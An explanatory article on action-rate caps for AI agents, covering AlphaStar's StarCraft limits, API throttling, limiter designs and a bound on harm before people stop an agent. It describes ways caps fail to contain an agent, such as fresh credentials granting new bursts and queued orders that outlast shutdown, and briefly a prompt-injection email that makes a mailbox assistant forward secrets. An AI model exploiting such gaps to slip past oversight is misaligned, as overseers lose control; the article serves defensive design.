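# Action-rate caps on AI agents, from game-playing limits to API throttling

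## What an action-rate cap is and why people impose one

An action-rate cap limits how many actions an automated system may take in a set period, such as a second, a minute or an hour, without restricting which actions it takes. Engineers have put such caps on game-playing programs, trading software and the bots that edit Wikipedia, and more recently on AI agents in which a language model operates other software.

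AlphaStar, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, reached the top league of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It was limited to 22 actions per five-second window, a maximum average of 264 a minute. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitoring layer between the program and the game that enforces the limit and doesn't count duplicate actions.

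Software agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, work under a cap on requests to the model. Each step of an agent's work takes at least one request through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which one program calls another. According to the *Rate limits* page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a customer on the lowest standard tier may send 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5 and 1,000 to the older Claude Opus 5. Managed Agents, a separate Anthropic service, allows 300 requests a minute that create something, such as a new agent or session, and 1,200 that only read. A request above the limit returns an error, and the program has to wait and try again. These limits apply to a whole organisation, so ten agents at one company share the same allowance.

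### The terms

For the purposes of rate caps, an agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions in a game, computer system or market without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the word more broadly for any compound software system that contains an AI model and acts within an environment. It treats the user's involvement as a separate design choice with five levels. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user does the planning and the agent helps on request. At the highest, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Rate caps matter most towards the upper end, because when a person must approve every action, that person already sets the rate.

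An action is whatever the cap counts, and that choice affects how much an agent can do under the cap. In StarCraft, AlphaStar can give one order to any subset of its units and have it count as one action, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that its actions are hard to compare with a human player's. API caps usually count requests, whether each contains ten words or a long document. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises developers who reach the request limit to pack several tasks into each request. This lets them do more work with the same number of requests, at least until they reach a second limit, on the amount of text per minute.

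A rate cap limits the number of actions per unit of time. A quota limits the total for a task or a long period, however fast the agent uses it up. A spending cap limits money. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, the cap is 500 dollars a calendar month, after which requests fail until the month ends or the customer obtains a higher limit. Any of these limits can be hard, blocking whatever exceeds it, or soft, only sending a warning.

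A burst is a large number of actions in a short part of the period a cap covers. GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code, generally permits 80 content-generating requests a minute and 500 an hour, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*. A program that makes 80 of these requests a minute reaches the hourly limit in six and a quarter minutes, running at nearly ten times its average for the hour, which is about eight a minute. A provider can limit bursts by measuring over shorter periods. Anthropic, for example, tells its customers that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second.

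### What a rate cap leaves alone

People easily confuse a rate cap with other ways of slowing AI down, such as a delay before each action. AlphaStar had both a cap and delays. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to a frame of the game, and it decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. Such delays make a system act later but don't necessarily reduce how many actions it takes. A program with a one-second delay could still issue a thousand commands a second, each based on information a second old.

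Stopping an agent at chosen points is different from capping its rate. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed, the output per unit of time, from pace, the way that speed is distributed over time. An agent that writes code at full speed but waits for a developer before it builds on an important design decision has a deliberate pace and no rate cap. A plain rate cap lowers the agent's top speed everywhere, regardless of which moments need a human.

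Limits on the computing power used for training restrict which models get built, whereas a rate cap restricts how an existing model is used. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) mentions proposals for treaties that would cap the computation used to train advanced models, and argues by analogy for legal ceilings on how much agency developers may build into a system. Slowing AI development as a whole is a broader measure still. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses a regulator who restrains how fast firms develop or deploy a risky technology, to preserve the option of halting later if it turns out to be too dangerous. Buying time to learn is also one reason people cap agents, but such a cap slows a running program and gains only minutes or hours.

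A cap on outside actions also leaves an agent free to reason, which is part of its appeal. An agent limited to five emails an hour can spend the whole hour deciding which five to send. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends separating reasoning from execution, so that a capable system can analyse a problem and recommend a course of action without the authority to carry out every recommendation itself. A rate cap is a weaker version of this, because the agent keeps its authority but can use it only a limited number of times in a given period. The paper also warns that people and other software can turn a model's output into actions even when the model has no direct access to anything, and this applies to rate caps too.

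API limits are a partial exception because every request to the model is a step of reasoning, so capping requests slows the agent's thinking as well as its actions. But the number of requests is a poor measure of how much the agent does, since one reply from the model can contain a script that deletes ten thousand files.

### Three purposes

The people who cap AlphaStar, a Claude customer and an email assistant want different things from the cap.

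DeepMind wanted a fair comparison with humans. Hands and reaction times limit how fast a person can play, and StarCraft's designers built the game around those limits. Removing them, as Vinyals and colleagues put it, "changes the nature of the game". Earlier StarCraft bots had executed tens of thousands of actions a minute, and a win at that speed is little evidence of good strategy. Vinyals and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time matches between humans and computers, so the team set the limits, including the figure of 22, in consultation with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher.

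API providers cap request rates to protect shared capacity and customers' budgets. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to protect against abuse, such as an attacker flooding the service with requests, to give all customers fair access, and to control the total load on its servers. Anthropic gives similar reasons and adds that limits reduce customers' unintentional overspending.

The remaining purpose of a cap, and the one that bears on AI safety, is to give people time to notice and stop a mistake. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers AI systems that have more functions, permissions or independence than their task requires. It recommends rate-limiting to reduce the number of unwanted actions in a given period, which gives monitoring a better chance of catching them before they do significant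 damage. OWASP lists this among measures that can limit the harm but won't prevent the fault. In its example, a malicious email tricks an assistant with mailbox access into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. Read-only access would have made the forwarding impossible. A limit on outgoing mail would only have slowed it, which helps little if a single message can carry the most sensitive information in the inbox.

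Concern about this kind of failure has grown. OWASP ranked excessive agency sixth in its 2025 list and third in its 2026 edition, which it says used real incident data as well as the community's ranking (OWASP, 2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that ordinary supervision may fall short because agents can operate at superhuman speed and scale, several of them may interact, and kill switches and rollbacks may not work once an agent has done something irreversible. A rate cap helps with the speed but doesn't make an agent's actions any easier to reverse.

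A cap can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for another. AlphaStar's cap made its matches more credible, but no supervisor could review 264 actions a minute. API limits protect servers, but if an agent allowed 4,000 requests a minute malfunctions and its owner takes ten minutes to react, it can make up to 40,000 requests before it is stopped. A cap of five emails an hour gives a supervisor plenty of time to review each one but doesn't protect the model provider's servers, because the agent can keep calling the model between emails.

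The way a cap is set often shows its purpose. OpenAI raises a customer's limits as the customer spends more, and Anthropic raises them as an account builds up a history. Both policies make sense for sharing capacity, but they don't consider how quickly the customer's staff could spot a fault, which would have to be the starting point for a cap meant for oversight.

### A bound on the harm

Simple arithmetic connects the cap to the harm. Let $T$ be the response time, from the first harmful action to the moment people have stopped the agent. Let $N(T)$ be the largest number of actions the cap allows in any stretch of that length, and $h$ the greatest harm that one action can do. Then

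$$\text{harm before the stop} \;\le\; N(T) \times h.$$

The agent takes at most $N(T)$ actions before the stop, and none of them does more harm than $h$.

Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to 50 dollars each, with a hard cap of six in any minute. It begins to refund people who are owed nothing, and the staff take 20 minutes to notice and switch it off. The cap allows 120 refunds in that time, so the company loses at most 6,000 dollars. Without a cap, an agent that issued ten refunds a second would issue 12,000, and the company could lose up to 600,000 dollars. Halving the cap, the response time, or the largest refund allowed would halve the maximum loss.

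If the company had instead capped refunds at 360 in any hour, the average rate would still be six a minute. But the faulty agent could issue all 360 in a burst within the first minute, which raises the bound to 18,000 dollars.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), a computer security paper, contains the closest published relative of this inequality. It considers an agent whose access an administrator has revoked, but whose credential (the digital pass it presents with each request) works until it expires. The number of unauthorised operations is at most the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's remaining life. A delay that nobody worried about when humans held the credentials therefore becomes a serious security risk with fast agents. If the credential has 60 seconds left, a person who makes about one request a second gets 60 through, while an agent making 100 a second gets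 6,000 through and one making 10,000 a second gets 600,000 through.

Parakhin's own remedy is a quota. The credential is good for $n$ operations, after which the agent must apply for a new one, and the authority refuses if it has revoked access. However fast the agent acts, it can perform at most $n$ unauthorised operations on that credential. His simulation with $n = 50$ gives exactly 50, but it rests on the same arithmetic as the theorem, so it is not independent evidence about real systems. He usefully distinguishes the quota from rate limiting, which slows an agent down but leaves it with a working credential. In terms of the inequality, if nobody ever notices the fault, $T$ has no upper limit, and under a rate cap alone neither does $N(T)$, whereas a quota still limits the operations on each credential to $n$.

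The consequence of each action needs its own limit. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a ceiling on the consequence of any single action that a customer-facing agent may take without human sign-off. It adds that this ceiling cannot limit the total consequence, because an agent can take many actions that each fall below it. Likewise, even a strict rate cap does very little to limit losses if a single permitted action can empty an account.

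The inequality also assumes that a hundred small actions together do no more damage than the sum of what each could do alone. For it to hold, the cap must count every way the agent can act, including through other agents it can set to work. Stopping the agent must also end the harm; otherwise, $h$ must include the harm from whatever an earlier action left running.

Even where all of this holds, a cap limits how many actions an agent can take in a given time, not which ones it takes. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar's limit created an "action economy" in which the program had to prioritise. An agent that responds to a cap by dropping its trivial actions and keeping the consequential ones will do fewer things, but perhaps nearly as much good or harm. The extra time may not help supervisors much either. Reichel and colleagues argue that oversight requires enough information to understand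 a decision as well as an opportunity to influence it, and slowing an agent does not by itself provide that information. Their paper is a research agenda based on a review of 20 sources, and they have not yet tested it on developers at work. It is therefore still unclear whether slowing an agent keeps people in charge of it or only changes which actions it takes.

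## How a rate limiter works

A rate limiter is software that enforces an action-rate cap. It sits between the agent and whatever the agent acts on, keeps a small record of past actions, and lets each new action through or holds it back. Four common designs are the fixed window, the sliding window, the token bucket and the leaky bucket. Two limiters with the same advertised rate but different designs can allow very different numbers of actions in a short period. The design therefore affects $N(T)$, the most actions that can get through in a time $T$, and so the bound on the harm.

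### Windows

A fixed-window limiter divides time into equal blocks, such as clock minutes. It stores the start of the current block and the number of actions in it so far. When an action arrives, the limiter checks whether a new block has begun and, if so, resets the count to zero. If the count is below the limit, the limiter adds one and lets the action through. *Rate limiting middleware in ASP.NET Core* (Kahbazi, Balliauw and Anderson), part of Microsoft's documentation for its web framework, describes the reset.

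The weakness is at the boundary between blocks. Under a limit of 60 a minute, an agent can take 60 actions in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next, which makes 120 in about two seconds. In general, a stretch of length $T$ can overlap one more block than the number needed to cover it. With a limit of $L$ per block of length $W$,

$$N(T) \;\le\; L\left(\left\lceil \tfrac{T}{W} \right\rceil + 1\right),$$

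where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The boundary can be expensive. The customer-service agent with a cap of 360 refunds in any hour could lose the company 18,000 dollars before staff stopped it. If the limiter counts by the clock hour instead, the agent can issue 360 refunds just before the hour and 360 just after, all within the 20 minutes that the staff need, and the possible loss doubles to 36,000 dollars.

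A sliding window removes this gap. The limiter stores the time of each action it allows. When a new action arrives, the limiter deletes the times that are more than a minute old, counts the rest, and allows the action only if the count is below the limit. No one-minute period can then contain more than 60 actions, though the agent can still take all 60 in one second. More generally, if the limit is $L$ actions per window of length $W$, the number of actions in any period of length $T$ satisfies $N(T) \le L\lceil T/W \rceil$.

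This precision requires more memory. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, calculates that a sliding window with a limit of 100 needs 800 megabytes for a million users, compared with 16 megabytes for a fixed window.

People also use "sliding window" for different rules. *Pricing4APIs* (2023), which proposes a model for describing API price plans, defines it as a window that opens with the customer's first request and closes a set time later. Under that rule, an agent could send one request to open the window, 59 more just before it closes and 60 just after, so the boundary problem returns. According to *Pricing4APIs*, most API documentation doesn't make clear which kind of window applies, and customers have to find out by testing.

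### Buckets

A token bucket works like an allowance that builds up while the agent is idle. The bucket holds at most $b$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens a second, and each action uses one. The limiter stores only the token count and the time of the last update. When an action arrives, the limiter multiplies the time since that update by $r$ and adds that many tokens, up to the limit of $b$. If the bucket then has at least one token, the limiter removes one and allows the action.

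*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, describes a bucket that holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds. The bucket starts full, and a packet (a small unit of data) arrives every millisecond. Just before each arrival, the bucket holds 4, 3⅓, 2⅔, 2, 1⅓ and ⅔ tokens. The first five packets get through, but the sixth doesn't, because each packet needs a whole token.

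The guarantee is

$$N(T) \;\le\; b + rT.$$

At the start of any period of length $T$, the bucket holds at most $b$ tokens, and refilling at rate $r$ adds at most $rT$ more. Each action takes one token and the token count can't go below zero, so at most $b + rT$ actions get through. With $b = 10$ and $r = 1$ a second, at most 70 actions pass in a minute. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997), an Internet standards-track document, states the same rule for data and applies it to every period, whenever it begins.

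If a company can tolerate $K$ actions during a response time $T$ and allows bursts of $b$ actions, the refill rate must be at most $(K - b)/T$. For example, a company that can tolerate 120 mistaken refunds in 20 minutes and wants to allow bursts of 20 can refill the bucket at five tokens a minute.

Potentially more harmful actions can use more than one token. If each token stands for a dollar, a bucket that holds 300 tokens and gains 300 a minute limits refunds to $6,300 in 20 minutes, whatever the size of each refund. The limiter then counts harm directly, provided that someone can estimate the harm before the action goes through.

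The leaky bucket comes in two versions. In one, each action adds a unit of water, the water drains at rate $r$, and the limiter refuses any action that would make the bucket overflow. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* points out that this is the token bucket in reverse, with the same guarantee. The other version is a queue. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) describes it as a bucket of fixed size from which the limiter processes requests at a constant rate, discarding any that don't fit. If an agent submits ten actions at once and the rate is one a second, they reach the outside world a second apart.

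The table gives the most actions that can get through under four limiters, each with a long-run average of one a second.

| Limiter | In 2 seconds | In 1 minute | In 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 60 a minute | 120 | 120 | 1,260 |
| Sliding window, 60 a minute | 60 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Token bucket, $b$ = 10, $r$ = 1 a second | 12 | 70 | 1,210 |
| Leaky bucket with a queue, 1 a second | 3 | 61 | 1,201 |

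The fixed window allows forty times as many actions as the queue over two seconds, but only about five per cent more over 20 minutes. If people need 20 minutes to stop an agent, the average rate matters and the choice between these four hardly does. The choice matters a great deal if an automatic monitor can stop the agent within seconds, or if the burst itself does the damage.

An operator can also combine limiters, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's nested windows. An action must then satisfy all of them, so the lowest bound applies. A bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains one a second, paired with a bucket that holds 100 and gains ten a minute, allows up to 70 actions in a minute but only 700 in an hour. The smaller bucket alone would allow 3,610 in an hour.

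### What happens to the excess

Most web services reject requests over the limit with an error code, usually 429, and may include how long to wait. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), still a draft, proposes a standard way for servers to publish their limits and the current state of a customer's allowance, so that programs can slow down before reaching the limit.

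A rejected action happens later only if the agent retries it. According to Farkiani and colleagues, most implementations also count rejected requests towards the limit. If a sliding window with that rule allows 60 requests a minute, an agent that retries more often than that keeps the window full and locks itself out until it pauses. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the agent waits for a random time before each retry and doubles the maximum wait after each failure.

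Backoff works poorly when many programs share a limit, because none of them can see how busy the others are. Farkiani and colleagues tested this with up to 100 simulated clients sharing a token bucket that held 100 tokens and gained 80 a minute, which allows 500 requests in five minutes. They compared backoff with a method in which each client keeps its own token bucket, raising the refill rate after a success and cutting it by about half after a rejection. On 800 requests from a real website's log, this method produced 70 per cent fewer rejections than backoff but took 21 per cent longer to finish. When clients also shared reports of how busy they were, rejections fell by 93 per cent and the work took 28 per cent longer. The clients followed fixed retry rules, so the experiment doesn't show what a language-model agent would do after an error. Better retrying also doesn't change the cap,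 which remains $b + rT$.

A limiter can instead queue the excess. Linux's token bucket filter does this up to a configured length, according to the Arch Linux manual page *TC(8)*. The agent needn't retry, but its actions may take effect long after it chose them. Suppose an agent issues two orders a second and the limiter releases one. After ten minutes, 600 orders are waiting. If the staff switch off the agent but forget the queue, orders keep going out for another ten minutes. The response time in the harm inequality must therefore run until someone has emptied the queue. An agent that mistakes the lack of a response for a failure and resends its orders lengthens the queue and may pay the same bill twice.

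Silently dropping actions over the limit is the harshest treatment and the easiest to build. The agent isn't told that its email was dropped, so it may carry on as though the email had gone out, or send it again and again. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the example of a sender that transmits at 8 megabits a second to a customer with a 2-megabit limit. The limiter can discard three-quarters of the traffic, but unless the sender learns of the loss, the line leading to the limiter stays just as full. Similarly, a cap that silently drops an agent's actions protects the outside world while the agent uses up its computing budget on actions that never happen.

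A limiter can also send the excess actions to a person for approval. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a similar gate in its software for running AI agents on programming projects, but that gate applies to chosen types of operation rather than to actions that exceed a rate. When a person reviews the excess, their pace also limits the agent. If an agent produces ten excess actions an hour and the reviewer gets through six, the backlog grows by four an hour, and retries add duplicates to it. The reviewer may then start approving actions without reading them.

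Some limiters mark the excess and let it through, which makes the cap soft. Under the service Wroclawski specifies, the network must try to deliver traffic above the limit whenever it has room. The formula then defines which traffic is entitled to good service but no longer limits how much gets through.

### Limits on simultaneous tasks

A rate limit restricts how often tasks start, whereas a concurrency limit restricts how many run at once. To enforce a concurrency limit, the software adds an identifier to a list when a task starts and removes it when the task ends. It refuses new tasks while the list is full. Guan recommends concurrency limits for work such as file uploads and long-running requests, where too many at once would exhaust the server's resources.

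A rate limit caps how often an agent can start tasks, a concurrency limit caps how many it can run at once, and neither implies the other. An agent that may start one task a minute can have 180 running together if each lasts three hours. If it may run only one task at a time but each lasts half a second, it can complete 120 a minute. A concurrency limit helps people who have to shut everything down, because it caps the number of tasks they must find and stop.

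GitHub uses both. By default, it runs only one agent job at a time for each AI engine and stops the job's agent step after 20 minutes. A project can also limit each user to, for example, five runs an hour, and the software cancels any run above that. Users who can change the project's code are exempt by default, so the limit applies mainly to outsiders.

Another limit applies to agents that start other agents. If each agent could start three more, the fifth round would create 243 new ones. GitHub therefore lets a workflow assign work to only one agent by default, so a chain grows by one agent at each step. If a project raises this number, the software waits ten seconds between assignments, and nobody can turn that delay off.

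### Whose actions the limiter adds up

Every limiter needs a key, the label under which it counts actions. The key may identify a single agent, a password-like credential, a user's account, an internet address or a whole organisation. In Guan's version of the token bucket, each new key starts with a full bucket. If the key is a credential, an agent that can obtain new ones can therefore get a fresh burst with each, and with $k$ credentials it can take up to $k(b + rT)$ actions in time $T$.

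The same calculation applies to separate agents. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* shows that $n$ senders, each with a bucket of size $b$ and a refill rate $r$, together behave like one sender with a bucket of $nb$ and a rate of $nr$. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Even if each could take only one action a minute, together they could take 500 a second. Over a ten-minute response time, they could take 300,000 actions, plus up to 30,000 more if every agent started with one token saved.

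Anthropic's agents don't seem to work much faster than that on average. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that they made more than a billion decisions in August, which is about 370 a second. If all of those came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one roughly every 80 seconds. A cap of one a minute per agent would therefore be above the average rate and would limit only bursts.

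Bursts from independent senders seldom coincide, so network engineers can usually plan for much less than $nb$. That assumption is less safe for agents, because thousands of copies of one model that receive the same faulty instruction may all act on it at once.

A limit on the total deals with this case, but the agents have to share it. If all 30,000 agents split 60 actions a minute equally, each could act about once every eight hours. Otherwise, a few busy agents could use up the allowance and leave the rest with nothing. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a hierarchy that combines individual limits with a shared one. For example, one sender may transmit two packets a millisecond and another three, but together they may transmit only four. When both are busy, each gets four-fifths of its own rate. An operator could likewise give each agent a small bucket to contain individual malfunctions,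 and the whole group a larger bucket to contain shared faults.

A shared limit also needs a shared count, which is hard to keep when many servers handle the actions. In Guan's example, two servers both read a count of 31, add one, and write 32, when the correct count is 33. Reading and writing the count in a single uninterruptible operation prevents this error. Network failures are harder to handle, because the machines that keep the count may lose contact with one another and lose the record of some actions. Guan accepts this because losing a few counts is better than turning away all legitimate traffic. That is reasonable for a cap that protects a server from overload. If the cap is meant to limit the harm an agent can do, lost counts mean that more than $N(T)$ actions can get through, and it is safer to refuse every action until the count is reliable again.

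## AlphaStar: what the caps on a StarCraft program did

StarCraft II offers an unusually detailed record of a capable program playing under an action-rate cap. A replay file stores every command each player gave, so anyone can count AlphaStar's actions and see what it used them for. DeepMind also tightened the cap between the program's first matches against professionals, in December 2018, and its games on the public ladder in 2019. In a separate experiment, DeepMind trained versions of the program under seven settings of the cap, from no actions to no limit.

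### Why speed pays in StarCraft

In a standard match, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to make buildings, more workers and an army. A player who loses every building loses the match. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and strategies. A match lasts about ten minutes and has no turns, so both players give commands continuously.

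Players call running the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro". Speed helps with both, but it matters most in a fight. A player who pulls back each damaged unit just before it dies, and aims the whole army's fire at one enemy at a time, can beat a larger force. That takes several well-aimed commands a second. But speed isn't enough to win a match. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) points out that simple bots have for years controlled dozens of units individually, which no human can do, and still couldn't beat a highly skilled player.

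### The cap in the first matches

On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch five games to none. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. DeepMind had trained the program only for Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. MaNa specialises in Protoss, but TLO normally plays Zerg and had to switch races.

The program worked under four limits at once, and the software dropped any action that exceeded one of them. The team says it took the values from statistics on human players.

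| Period | Limit, as a rate per minute | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The cap let the program use its whole five-second allowance of 50 actions in one second, a rate of 3,000 actions per minute (APM), and then wait for four. The game itself would have slowed it a little, because StarCraft advances in steps of 45 milliseconds. If the program gave at most one command per step, 50 commands would take just over two seconds. The team had matched the total that a very fast professional can reach in five seconds, a rate of 600 APM, but such a player can't fit 50 different, precisely aimed commands into two of those seconds.

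DeepMind also counted actions differently from the on-screen display that spectators saw. DeepMind counted each command from the program as one action. The game counts a command with a target, such as a move or an attack, as two actions, a command without a target as one, and a camera movement as none. Viewers saw AlphaStar's on-screen APM pass 1,000 during fights and wondered how that was possible under a cap of 600. With targeted commands counted twice, the display could show up to 1,200 while the program stayed within its limit.

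### Where the players reached their peaks

In an analysis for AI Impacts, a research group that studies progress in AI, Korzekwa measured both players' speed in AlphaStar's second game against MaNa. AlphaStar was slower on both measures, averaging 180 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 270 and reaching 495 APM to MaNa's 615 over their fastest five seconds.

In the replay, however, MaNa reached his peak action rate early in the game, when little was happening, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. Korzekwa suggests that MaNa may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. It kept its units bunched together, aimed at MaNa's most vulnerable units first, used a special ability to lift others off the ground, and then attacked his workers. During the battle it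 also gave a few orders to keep production going at its base.

To see whether humans ever fight at that speed, Korzekwa examined 15 tournament replays between professionals and the five games against MaNa. He found the replays by asking StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals. For each player, he recorded the three fastest five-second periods and two to four other five-second periods of fighting. He then watched the replay to judge whether each of the three fastest periods happened during combat.

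Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat they mostly peaked at about 200 to 350. Some went higher, but they were usually also giving rapid orders to their bases, and Korzekwa couldn't confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 on combat commands alone. One professional won with a combat peak of only 215. In the games AlphaStar won against MaNa, its lowest peak was just under 500. Korzekwa found 14 occasions when AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat, and six when it averaged more than 500 for longer than five seconds.

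He admits several weaknesses in the method. He isn't an expert player, and he judged by eye which periods counted as combat. His replay software seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which could matter a lot when each period lasts only five. The choice of five seconds was somewhat arbitrary, and his way of finding replays may have missed some kinds of fast play. But a search for exceptionally fast professionals should, if anything, have raised the human figures, so his choice of replays is unlikely to explain a gap that appeared in all five games.

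### Speed, precision or strategy

In *AlphaStar* (2019), its announcement of the matches, DeepMind credited the victories to better macro and micro decisions, not to a faster click rate, quicker reactions or direct access to the game's data. It reported averages of 277 actions per minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. These averages don't support the claim very well. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

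DeepMind's averages are also about one and a half times Korzekwa's. He measured one game and DeepMind measured all of them, but the clock may also account for part of the difference. According to *APM Types*, the documentation for the replay-analysis program Sc2gears, StarCraft's internal clock runs about 1.38 times as fast as real time at the usual speed setting. The same commands therefore produce a higher figure per real minute than per game minute.

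Other observers thought critics of AlphaStar's speed had overlooked its precision. The program gave commands by coordinates and unit identifiers, so it never misclicked. It also saw every visible part of the map at once, whereas MaNa had to move a camera. In one game, it attacked him from three sides with Stalkers, a common Protoss unit, and pulled back damaged ones on all three fronts. MaNa might have managed as many commands, but he couldn't have selected single units in three separate groups so accurately. He considered unit control the program's greatest strength and the main reason it won.

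A cap limits how many commands a player gives, but a more precise player achieves more with each one. Even if both players had the same cap and the same APM, AlphaStar's precision would have let it get more from its actions than MaNa did from his.

DeepMind tried to isolate the effect of the camera by training a version of AlphaStar that had to move one. On the company's internal ratings, this version was almost as strong as the original. But MaNa beat a prototype of it in a live match in January 2019 by repeatedly raiding its base with a small force while AlphaStar marched its whole army back and forth. The prototype had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training were the most likely causes of the loss, but he doesn't rule out that MaNa found a flaw the earlier versions shared.

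Overall, Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he finds this harder to establish than many critics assumed. The replays do show that a cap based on human action totals let the program fight faster than any professional in his sample.

### Did AlphaStar save its actions?

Replays show that AlphaStar played fastest in combat. Korzekwa writes that it "seems to reserve a substantial portion of its limited actions budget" for the critical moment, but it is an inference that the program had held actions back beforehand. A simpler explanation is that there may have been less worth doing between battles, in which case a program with no cap would show the same pattern.

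The cap left AlphaStar little room to save actions for later. The longest limit covered 60 seconds, so holding back an action two minutes before a battle gained the program nothing. AlphaStar also seems to have had plenty of actions to spare. It averaged 180 APM in the second game, or about 250 if Korzekwa's figure needs converting to real time, and the limit was 300. DeepMind's limiter probably counted even fewer, since the game counts many commands twice. The 15- and 30-second limits might still have mattered in a long battle, in which case a few quiet seconds beforehand would have helped.

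One could test the idea by running the same program without the cap. If it acted more often between battles, that would suggest it had been saving actions, and if nothing changed, the cap wasn't the cause. Korzekwa couldn't make the comparison because he had only replays of the capped program.

A supervisor who saw only the average of 180 actions per minute (APM) would miss the five seconds at 495 APM that probably decided the game. This would be true whether or not the program planned its bursts.

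### The tighter cap of 2019

The 2019 version's cap cut the largest five-second burst from 50 actions in December to 22. It lowered the nominal limit per minute by only 12 per cent, from 300 actions to 264. These counts aren't exactly comparable, because the new cap ignored duplicate actions. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, that the team had also set limits over longer periods, so the real maximum per minute may have been below 264.

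This version also had to use a camera and had the delays described earlier. In a test by Vinyals and colleagues, versions trained only to imitate human games beat the game's built-in "elite" bot 96 per cent of the time without the camera restriction and 87 per cent with it.

AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's matchmaking service, against people who had agreed to take part. Its final ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating at 6,334 from his 200 most recent matches, so the program was rated slightly below TLO, whom its predecessor had beaten 5–0. The tighter cap may have contributed, but DeepMind had also added the camera and more maps and races, and TLO had not played his usual race in those five games.

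TLO, who worked with the team and co-wrote the paper, thought the restrictions improved AlphaStar's play. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that its earlier style was "a little bit degenerate" and often relied on a single type of unit and one perfectly executed attack. He said he saw a greater variety of strategies soon after the team restricted AlphaStar's APM. This was his impression, and he had a stake in the project.

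Korzekwa briefly looked at some 2019 replays from accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar. The peaks reached only about 380 APM and didn't occur in combat. If those accounts were AlphaStar, its tendency to peak in combat had weakened or disappeared under the tighter limit on bursts.

### How a cap of 264 allowed a peak of 823

Vinyals and colleagues give 2019 statistics for AlphaStar and the humans it played on Battle.net. They use effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out commands that have no effect, such as selecting a unit that is already selected. The 99.9th percentile is the speed a player exceeded only 0.1 per cent of the time.

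| Race and player | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran, humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss, AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss, humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg, AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg, humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's maximum APMs are two to three times its nominal limit of 264. Vinyals and colleagues say only that converting between the program's actions and the game's APM is "non-trivial", but the counting rules could explain some of the difference. If all 22 actions in a five-second period had targets and the game counted each as two, it would record 44 actions, or 528 a minute. That is high enough to explain the 99.9th percentiles for Terran and Protoss, but not the one for Zerg or any of the maximums.

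Repeated commands could account for the rest. The action settings that Vinyals and colleagues list include a "repeat" field, which tells the game to issue a command several times. The duplicates don't count towards the cap, so one counted action can presumably become several in the game's statistics. Zerg should benefit most, because Zerg players produce armies by giving the same command to many larvae. Korzekwa describes a ten-second burst in which Serral, a leading Zerg player, gave about 100 commands, about a third of them by holding down a key.

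Another setting, "queued", adds a command to a unit's list of orders instead of carrying it out at once. Each queued order still has to be issued, so queuing doesn't by itself get more commands past the limiter. But it lets the program issue an order in a quiet moment for the unit to carry out later, perhaps during a battle. As with a limiter that queues actions, if AlphaStar were switched off, its units would still carry out the orders already on their lists.

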